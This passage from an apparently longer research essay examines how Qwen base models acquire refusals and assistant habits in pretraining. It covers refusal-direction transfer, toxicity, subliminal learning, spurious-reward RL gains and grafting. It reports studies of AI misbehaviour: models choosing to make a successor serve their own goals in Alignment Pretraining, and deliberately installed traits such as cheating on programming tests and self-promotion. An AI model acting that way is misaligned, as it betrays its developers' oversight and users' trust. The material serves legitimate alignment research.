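*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* finds that a base model's refusal direction often works badly in the instruct model. One might expect it to work there if pretraining had already produced the whole refusal mechanism. The researchers computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and added them while the models read 100 other harmless requests.

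The base model's refusal direction transferred partially to Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat. It made the chat model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the chat model's own direction. The transfer was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B's instruct version, which refused 8 of 100 requests with the base model's direction and all 100 with its own. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with only supervised fine-tuning refused 85 with the base model's direction.

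The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different transfers. In their main tests, Kissane and colleagues put chat directions into base models, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* puts base directions into later models. The two-number example shows how the first transfer could succeed while the second fails. Suppose both models refuse whenever the first number is above 3.5, and the second number reflects the request's subject, such as crime. The chat model's direction is (3, 0), as before. The base model seldom refuses, so its numbers for harmful and harmless requests differ mostly in the second number, and its direction is (1, 4).

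Take a harmless request at (1, 3). Adding the chat direction gives (4, 3), and either model refuses. Adding the base direction gives (2, 7), and neither does. The two directions also point in quite different ways. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is

(3×1 + 0×4) / (3 × √17) ≈ 0.24.

But if the researchers multiply the base direction by three, the result is (4, 15), and the model refuses. Kissane and colleagues could adjust this multiplier, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added each direction at its original size. Some of the poor transfer could therefore reflect a base direction that contains the right signal but too weakly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.1-8B the base direction did work in the base model itself, where it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, and its similarity to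 the later models' directions was very low.

Nguyen and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their three training methods all changed the model's refusal direction, and each produced a different one. They tested their own fine-tuned versions, not Qwen's released assistant, but the result suggests that later training does more than strengthen a direction left over from pretraining.

The Qwen1.5-0.5B base and chat models seem to share part of a refusal mechanism. The base model responds to the chat model's refusal direction, so it isn't unaligned in the internal sense, but the chat model responds only partly to the base model's direction. Nobody seems to have published the same transfer tests on Qwen3.5. They would be especially useful there because a base checkpoint that refuses 97.5% of harmful requests should yield a much clearer direction than one that refuses only occasionally.

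### Toxic text

Toxicity tests usually give a model the beginning of a passage and score what it writes next. These prompts contain no request for the model to refuse, so a base model that has learned to decline requests in conversations might still continue a racist rant in the same tone.

No published test seems to compare a Qwen base checkpoint with its instruct version in this way. The nearest figures come from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), in which models continue 1,199 difficult passages from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. An automatic service, Perspective API, scores the continuations. Before detoxification, 29.5% of Qwen3-4B's continuations were toxic, compared with 58.8% for Gemma 2 2B and 63.9% for GPT-2 Large, a much older model.

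That paper's table labels these rows "base model", but the label may only mean the model without the detoxification method. Qwen3-4B is the name of the assistant, so the 29.5% can't safely be attributed to the base checkpoint. If the figure is for the assistant, then even a post-trained Qwen model can continue toxic text fairly often.

Studies of other model families suggest that a proper comparison might find Qwen's base models more toxic than its instruct models. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) tested four Llama and Gemma models, and all four produced less toxic text after instruction tuning. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.1 responded to toxic prompts with toxic text with a probability above 98%, and that the instruct versions it tested were less toxic.

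Base models also match the toxicity of the prompt more closely than instruct models do. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, the correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for base models and 0.44 for instruct models. Qwen's base models probably follow the same pattern, but their text may be less toxic overall, since Qwen has filtered offensive material or labelled text for safety in some generations. Running the same passages through Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-4B as plain text, without a chat template, would test this with little compute.

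## Is Qwen's training data the cause?

Qwen's training data is probably why the Qwen2.5 base models answer bare mathematics questions. The case is much weaker for refusals, because text other than instruction and synthetic data can also lead a base model to refuse, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether Qwen's instruction and synthetic data contained refusals. Without a test on Qwen's own corpus, the evidence comes from comparing existing models and from smaller models that other teams pretrained.

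### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is the instruction data that the Qwen team deliberately added. Another is that the synthetic text carries the style of the instruct models that wrote it, which could show in textbook chapters as well as in replies. Chatbot transcripts have also spread across the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a web crawl will collect some of them. Filters that remove harmful text may contribute by leaving the model fewer examples to imitate. The model could also learn to refuse from novels, letters and forum posts, in which people declined requests long before chatbots existed.

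The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Answers to bare requests | Refusals | Where else the behaviour should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate instruction data | yes, mostly in the subjects it covers | only if the data includes some | models from developers who add similar data |
| Manner of the instruct models | yes, if they wrote questions and answers | yes, in the wording of Qwen's assistants | mainly in Qwen, and more in later generations |
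| Chatbot transcripts on the web | sometimes | yes, often in ChatGPT's wording | any model trained on web text from 2023 or later |
| Removal of harmful text | no change | no change, but milder text | models from developers who filter heavily |
| Human refusals in older text | no change | yes, in short and plain wording | models of every period |

LLaMA 1 and Pythia were trained on text that predates ChatGPT, so they refused requests without having learned from chatbot transcripts or Qwen's data. The natural explanation is that they learned from human refusals in their training text. LLaMA 1's blunt wording fits this explanation, but the commenter who searched Pythia's corpus found no refusals like Pythia's. Pythia may have combined what it had learned about people declining requests with the prompt's description of a polite assistant, but this is a guess.

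In the GuidedBench test, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused more than twice as often as the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Human refusals in the training data can't easily explain such a large difference between models of the same period, because all three developers could use the same old books and many of the same chatbot transcripts. The gap suggests a cause particular to Qwen, such as its instruction data, its synthetic text or an undeclared training step, though the prompt layout could also explain it.

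Qwen's question-answer data is the explanation that best fits the mathematics results. Chatbot transcripts on the web should have helped Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3-Base too, yet both answered less often without a template. But these results can't separate the effect of the question-answer format from the effect of the writer's style, because instruct models wrote many of Qwen's question-answer pairs.

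Filters are the hardest explanation to check, because there is no clear toxicity score for a Qwen base checkpoint.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Several of these causes can act at once, and their effects don't simply add up. The same rough estimate as for mathematics answers applies to refusals:

P(refusal | request) ≈ r / (r + c),

where r is the number of passages in which someone refuses and c is the number in which someone complies. Take a corpus with r = 10 and c = 90, so that the model refuses 10% of the time. The developer could then change the corpus in two ways:

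- A filter that removes two thirds of the compliant passages gives 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%.
- Synthetic text with 30 more refusals gives 40 / (40 + 90) ≈ 31%.
- Both together give 40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%.

The filter alone raises the rate by 15 points, and adding the synthetic text to the unfiltered corpus raises it by about 21, but doing both raises it by 47. Removing the synthetic text from the final corpus lowers the rate by 32 points, so the text's effect depends on whether the corpus is filtered. Even someone with Qwen's whole corpus therefore couldn't attribute a fixed percentage of the final rate to each cause.

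A real filter might also work less well than this one. If it deletes every passage that contains a harmful request, it deletes the refusals along with the compliant replies.

### Controlled tests of instruction data

Pretraining several models that differ only in their data avoids this problem. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this for instruction data in *Instruction Pre-Training*, using models with 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

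The researchers first trained a model to read a passage and write pairs of requests and responses about it. They then applied the model to 40 million of the 200 million web texts in their corpus. It wrote about five pairs per text, or 200 million in total. The pairs came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion tokens of web text.

The team trained three 500-million-parameter models on the same number of tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks. The first trained on web text alone and averaged 45.1. The second also trained on the existing task datasets that the team had used to build the pair-writing model. It averaged 44.4, mainly because its score on one reading test was almost 11 points lower. The third model's data included those datasets and the 200 million new pairs, and it averaged 46.6. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new pairs raised the average from 48.6 to 49.7.

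These gains are small, but a larger difference appeared after pretraining, when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the 500-million-parameter models on instructions. They tracked the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Before tuning, the model with the new pairs scored 25.3 and the model without them scored 25.4, both about as good as guessing. During tuning, the model with the pairs soon pulled ahead. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because its pretraining tasks resembled the tuning tasks. If so, instruction data can prepare a base model for assistant training without changing its MMLU score beforehand.

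A newer study helps separate the effect of synthetic text's format from the effect of the model that generated it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, using the Qwen2 architecture but none of Qwen's weights or data. In most runs, half of the text was educational web pages and half was pages of the same kind rewritten by a small Gemma model.

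Training on the web pages alone gave an average benchmark score of 11.8. Rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia raised the score to 13.1, turning them into varied questions and answers raised it to 14.6, and turning them into mathematics problems with solutions raised it to 15.3. The size of the rewriting model mattered much less. Mathematics problems from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave 14.8, slightly below the result from the 1-billion-parameter model.

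This supports the view that the question-answer format raises benchmark scores more than a strong model's writing style does. The same may not be true of behaviour, since a larger assistant might pass on more of its politeness or caution without affecting these benchmarks.

Neither study reports refusals, harmful answers or how often the models answered a bare request. Both make it plausible that Qwen's data improved its base models' task performance, and the effect probably has the same direction at Qwen's scale. But they can't explain the high refusal rate of Qwen3.5-9B's base checkpoint.

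### Controlled tests of safety data

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to refusals. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used language models to rewrite much of the harmful text. Some of it became educational text with context and warnings. The worst became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses and explains why, and they turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson too. They also marked unsafe passages with a special token.

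Researchers pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters and tested them before any fine-tuning. Because these were base models, they rewrote harmful requests as passages to complete. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the model trained on standard data and 11% of the time against the model trained with the full set of safety measures. Pretraining data can therefore make a base model much less likely to produce harmful text.

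To see which part of the data mattered, the team trained more models, adding another part each time. It tested these models only after instruction tuning, safety tuning, and then further training on school math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after all tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6 |
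| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| Moral education added | 20.0 |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on everything. This is evidence against filtering being the main reason a Qwen checkpoint refuses, although milder filtering might have a different effect. Maini and colleagues think the model couldn't respond well to harm it had never seen. The narrower range of text could also have hurt the model in other ways.

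In Maini and colleagues' results, the refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. These gains also depend on the order in which the ingredients were added, because each one joined a mixture that already contained the previous ones.

The experiment shows that refusals in pretraining text can have a lasting effect. But Maini and colleagues wrote their text to make models safer, while the Qwen team describes its synthetic data as a way to teach mathematics, code and general knowledge. Any refusals in Qwen's data were probably much rarer than in theirs.

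Text can also change an assistant's behaviour without showing an assistant in conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. These were mostly about AI systems and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one set of documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the responsible action, and in the other they chose the harmful one. The team removed most discussion of AI from another model's training corpus.

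In the test, each base model read that it was an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it serve the developers' goals or the model's own. The numbers below are the percentages of misaligned choices. The team wrote the documents to match the scenarios in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Matched scenarios | New scenarios |
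|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about responsible AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about responsible AI had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, but the effect of those about misbehaving AI was small and did not carry over. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

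Timing matters for Qwen because its team increased the share of synthetic data late in Qwen3's pretraining. In further runs, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of documents only near the end, which moved the base models' scores more than spreading ten times as many tokens through the whole run. The late documents made up about 0.09% of all training text. The same share of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be about 33 billion, or less than 2% of its synthetic text if that totaled 2 trillion tokens.

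So Qwen3 had more than enough synthetic text for an effect of this size, if enough of it showed how an AI assistant behaves. The Qwen team doesn't report using any documents written to show this. It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the share of such text or the absolute amount. Finally, choosing between two written options is not the same as refusing a request.

The effect partly persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about responsible AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, although it had done worse before.

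### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The training text discussed so far either shows the behaviour or describes it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. If this happened in Qwen's pretraining, an earlier assistant could have passed on its caution through algebra solutions that contained no refusals.

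*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) follows the usual procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it to love cats, then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the lists. The student never sees the prompt about cats, but it names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

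A simplified case shows why a shared starting point should help. Suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any training text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

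s = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. This guarantee would not hold if the two models started from unrelated weights, because JΔ would no longer describe the difference between them.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student model trained on a prompted teacher's outputs learns a direction in its activations similar to the one the prompt produced in the teacher. These directions seem to be specific to each model. When the researchers steered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen2.5 model with the same trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B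 got better at counting letters after training on another copy's answers to unrelated instructions. It also reports that transfer failed between different base models.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the most thorough test, finds that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. It used base models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and a different order of training data, those figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points.

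Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, but their student model learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Qwen's reports describe pretraining on text that earlier models wrote, which contains much less information about those models than their probabilities would.

### Which Qwen models share a starting point

Qwen's documentation can be used to check this condition for some models. The last column of the table is inferred from how the models were initialized, since the reports don't discuss subliminal learning.

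| Model in training | Starting weights | Writer of synthetic text | Shared start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-72B | intermediate Qwen2-72B checkpoint | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | yes, very nearly |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B and 7B | intermediate Qwen2 checkpoints of the same sizes | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | no, different sizes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct | none known |
| Qwen3 | not disclosed | Qwen2.5 models | none known |
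| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Next base model | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | no, different sizes |

Qwen2-Math-72B is the only clear match. According to Yang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math report, it started from a checkpoint of the same training run that later produced its teacher's base model. The small difference between that checkpoint and the base model may not matter, since Tang and colleagues found strong transfer between different checkpoints of one Pythia run when both came from late enough in training.

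Models of different sizes can't start from the same weights, which rules out shared initialisation for the smaller Qwen2-Math models. For Qwen3, the team reports no shared initialisation with the Qwen2.5 models that generated its synthetic text. If Qwen3 started from random weights, it would get at most the weak kind of transfer.

Even for Qwen2-Math-72B, the training conditions were unfavourable for the effect. Pretraining normally changes all of a model's weights, but Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only with LoRA and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

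The effect also depends on the prompt. At one LoRA size, a Qwen student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When it was tested without that prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. If the Qwen team used plain text without a system prompt in pretraining, a trait learned then might not appear when the model is used with its chat template.

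A trait can also remain inside a model that doesn't show it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by the previous one. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but they could still detect the change in its activations. A base checkpoint that doesn't refuse might therefore still have inherited traits from an earlier assistant.

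These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, which are very different from refusals. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) is more relevant to Qwen's rewritten web pages and documents. It reports that training on even faithful paraphrases can shift a model towards the writer's preferences by up to 19 percentage points. But subliminal learning is at most a minor explanation for most Qwen base models, because they don't seem to share a starting point with their teachers. If an instruct model's text openly contains refusals, any model can learn them by ordinary prediction, whether or not the two models share a starting point.

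### What would settle the question

The evidence supports attributing the bare mathematics answers to Qwen's question-answer data, though Qwen2.5's other data might have contributed. It doesn't support attributing refusals to the question-answer data, because they could also come from older text, chatbot transcripts, the prompt layout or undeclared training.

Alibaba could answer much of this without releasing the corpus. The most useful figures would be the counts of refusals in Qwen's instruction and synthetic data at each pretraining stage. If those counts were close to zero, the manner of the instruct models would be a poor explanation for refusals. Alibaba could also state whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base had any training beyond pretraining, and release a checkpoint from just before a late stage.

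Outsiders can already compare Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Alibaba has published both base checkpoints. The math model started from Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on about a trillion more tokens of mathematical text. Researchers could give both models the same harmful requests in the same plain layout. A higher refusal rate in the math model would suggest that question-answer data affects refusals even when the data is about other subjects, while an unchanged rate would suggest that its influence is narrower.

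A small training experiment could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers could take an open base model with known pretraining data and train four copies of it on another billion tokens. One copy would get only web text, and a second would also get questions with human-written answers. The other two would get web text and questions answered by a Qwen instruct model, with refusals removed for one of them. Comparing the two copies trained on Qwen's answers would show the effect of the refusals, and comparing the copy trained without refusals to the one trained on human answers would show the effect of the assistant's manner.

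Tice and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. If cost grows in proportion to tokens, a billion more tokens for a model of that size would take

20,000 × 1 / 550 ≈ 36 hours,

plus the cost of writing the data. The result would show what a known amount of Qwen-written text does to a base model. To work out how much it did to Qwen's own checkpoints, one would still need to know how much of that text Alibaba used.

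## How comparisons between base and tuned Qwen models mislead

Comparing a Qwen base checkpoint with a tuned version shows what changed between the two. Researchers are wrong to treat this difference as the whole effect of training on assistant-like text, because Qwen's pretraining data already contained some of that text.

### The part nobody can measure

Take any behaviour that researchers can score, such as the refusal rate, and define three quantities:

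- T is the tuned model's score.
- B is the released base checkpoint's score.
- N is the score the same model would have had if its pretraining had included no instruction-like data.

Anyone can measure T and B. Measuring N would require removing the instruction-like text from Qwen's corpus and pretraining another model on the rest, so nobody outside Alibaba can do it.

The full effect of assistant-like training is T − N. Adding and subtracting B gives

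T − N = (T − B) + (B − N).

A comparison of the two released checkpoints measures only T − B. Suppose that the tuned model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the base refuses 50%, and the model without instruction-like data would have refused 10%. Then

90 − 10 = (90 − 50) + (50 − 10), or 80 = 40 + 40.

Someone who compared the two checkpoints would credit post-training with 40 points and miss the 40 that came from pretraining.

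The 40-point gain from post-training also depends on the base model's starting score. If the same post-training would have brought the cleaner model to 90% too, it would have added 80 points to that model. It adds only 40 to the released base because pretraining had already added the other 40.

The base checkpoint of Qwen3.5-9B already refused 97.5% of the requests in GuidedBench, and post-training raised that to 100%. The small increase doesn't show that Alibaba's safety training is weak, because the rate could not have risen further.

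The base checkpoint's score limits how large the hidden term, B − N, can be. A refusal rate can't be negative, so N is at least 0 and B − N is at most B. If a base model refuses 3% of requests, instruction-like pretraining data can't have added more than 3 percentage points under that prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the limit is 97.5 points, which is too high to be useful. B − N could also be negative if training on thousands of helpful answers to homework questions made a model more willing to comply with all requests. T − B would then overstate the full effect.

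### Studies of what fine-tuning added inside the model

Researchers who study a model's internals often subtract the base model from the tuned one and examine what is left. This can hide whatever the two have in common. Suppose a feature linked to refusal has strength 4 in the base model and 5 in the tuned one, while a feature linked to a cheerful tone goes from 0 to 2. A list sorted by change would put cheerfulness above refusal, even though refusal is much stronger in the tuned model. Judging by the steering experiments, the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5 seem to share part of a refusal mechanism, so subtracting one from the other could hide it in a similar way.

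Nutter and colleagues do the subtraction with weights. They call their method grafting, and it rests on the identity

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base),

where θ_post and θ_base are the weights of the post-trained and base models, and Δ is the change that the base model's weights undergo when researchers train it on new documents. The left side is what they build: the instruct model plus Δ. The right side reads as a base model that first learned from the documents and then received Qwen's usual post-training.

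The algebra is exact, and the method needs only the weights that Alibaba released. Nutter and colleagues also infer that the knowledge they add is "largely orthogonal to what post-training changes", meaning that the two hardly interfere. But that inference covers only θ_post − θ_base. Any assistant habits that Qwen3 picked up in pretraining are part of θ_base, so the experiment can't show whether the new knowledge interferes with them.

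### Reinforcement learning from a Qwen base

The best-documented case of a misleading comparison comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives a model 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A typical study trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and reports how much its score rises on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This rise is T − B, where B is the score before reinforcement learning and T is the score after, and it is not a reliable measure of what the rewards taught the model.

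Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested that reading by making the rewards worse. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response the advantage

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The team changed only what earned a point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

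| Reward | What earns a point | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | a wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the spurious rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with correct ones.

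Training may have brought out something Qwen had already learned. Shao and colleagues found one such habit, which they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

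If each style had kept its accuracy, the switch alone would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%,

which accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points. Code reasoning is therefore probably a large part of the explanation but not all of it, and Shao and colleagues present it as a case study. The general Qwen2.5-7B shows that the habit itself isn't what matters. That model used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it, and nearly all of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped using code.

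Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction even though the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, usually by 20%, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that would bring it back.

In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which restrict movement in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token's probability rises on average. Random rewards thus make a model do more of what it was already likely to do. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, though scores in single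 runs still rose or fell by chance.

#### A low starting score

Part of the gain may be an artifact of the prompt. Shao and colleagues measured the starting score with Qwen's default system prompt. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training.

That would put the untrained model at about 68.8%. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% with the bare question. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, perhaps two points more than a good prompt achieves. The figures come from different evaluations, so that small difference could easily be noise. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, which is still a real improvement of nine or ten points.

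Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing the untrained model with and without its chat template. They write that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the template. They attribute the base model's low initial score to a lack of dialogue templates in its pretraining data, but Qwen's reports neither confirm nor rule this out.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against Qwen's official scores and an independent evaluation. Most of the papers had reported too low a score for the model before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when evaluated properly.

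#### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation for the gains, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer from the partial prompt in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced any of the endings.

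A benchmark problem followed by its solution counts as instruction data here, even if nobody put it in the corpus on purpose. Memorised problems are therefore part of B − N, a part that has little to do with mathematical skill.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test whether random rewards help on problems that Qwen can't have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and held back 300. Since the exact answers often had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

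For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a Llama instruct model on the same problems. It never beat its own best of 16 attempts, even with correct rewards. Qwen therefore seems to be better at mathematics than Llama. They acknowledge this but argue that it isn't why random rewards work on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards other than ground truth changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

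#### Later replies

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen et al. argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They agree that Qwen2.5-Math may be contaminated, and point out that its technical report acknowledges how similar MATH's training and validation sets are. But they propose that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that Chen et al. also found gains in models other than Qwen. It calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

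Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the hidden term in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint came from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Those 5 billion tokens were about 0.13% of the text the model had seen.

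The researchers had each checkpoint write a set of responses and assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each, so that the checkpoints learned from the same text with the same rewards.

| Who wrote the responses | Average gain, before mid-training | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 0.6 | 4.5 |
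| Checkpoint early in mid-training | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint started at 13.5% and the earlier one at 2.5%, so a small amount of late training data raised the baseline by 11 points. It also made the same later training several times as effective. The data that separates N from B can thus change T − B as well. A large gain from reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model may therefore come as much from Qwen's late pretraining data as from the reward.

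The results also weaken the claim that contamination is the full explanation, because the problems were new. They reduce the contrast between Qwen and OLMo too, but by less than the best runs suggest. One run reached 80.0%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have improved little or gotten worse. Mid-training also changed many kinds of data at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions and answers in particular caused the effect.

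In the first version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues suggested that training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations" from pretraining. They revised it in February 2026 to warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Values and faults installed in a base checkpoint

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a new value or a deliberate fault so they can study it. Ideally they would do this before post-training, but repeating post-training for every experiment takes too much compute, so Nutter and colleagues developed grafting as a substitute that needs much less.

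Their main tests on Qwen used Qwen3-14B-Base and four traits: concern for animal welfare, unusual optimism in certain contexts, cheating on programming tests, and self-promotion. For each trait they compared grafting with direct training of the instruct model. They asked the resulting models 200 questions meant to bring out the trait, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The unmodified instruct model averaged 24.5. Direct training raised the average to 60.9 and grafting to 53.6.

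Grafting did less damage to unrelated beliefs than direct training did. After direct training, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for the grafted model and 3% for the unmodified model. For Harry Potter, the figures were 55%, 25% and 1%.

The models compared all include the same post-training, so these scores are good evidence that grafting does less damage. Nutter and colleagues write that this advantage is "inherent to pre-instruction-tuning checkpoints", but Qwen3-14B-Base only partly fits that description, because Qwen's declared synthetic pretraining text includes instructions. A base checkpoint trained without that text might have taken on the new belief with even less damage, or might have expressed it less clearly after grafting.

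In their OLMo 3 results, only changes learned before supervised fine-tuning left the model's preferences intact, which supports part of this explanation. But the earliest checkpoint they tested had already been through mid-training, so the results don't show whether late pretraining data also matters.

Their experiment on emergent misalignment has the same gap. Bad financial advice gave much the same result as the medical advice. The grafted changes produced misaligned answers only when the researchers strengthened them, even after training three times as long.

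Nutter and colleagues conclude that the base model "already carries what is needed" for narrow bad advice to spread. That is a fair description of the released checkpoint, but testing whether ordinary text is enough to produce this effect would require a model pretrained without instruction-like data. An early OLMo checkpoint might come close.

### When the comparison is sound

None of this matters when measuring what a particular post-training step changes in the base model. A company that wants to know whether its safety data makes Qwen3-8B-Base refuse more should compare how often the model refuses before and after training on that data. T − B is the effect of the data, and N is irrelevant because the company will never deploy the model that N describes.

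Comparisons between two methods are safer still. If both start from the same base,

(T₁ − B) − (T₂ − B) = T₁ − T₂,

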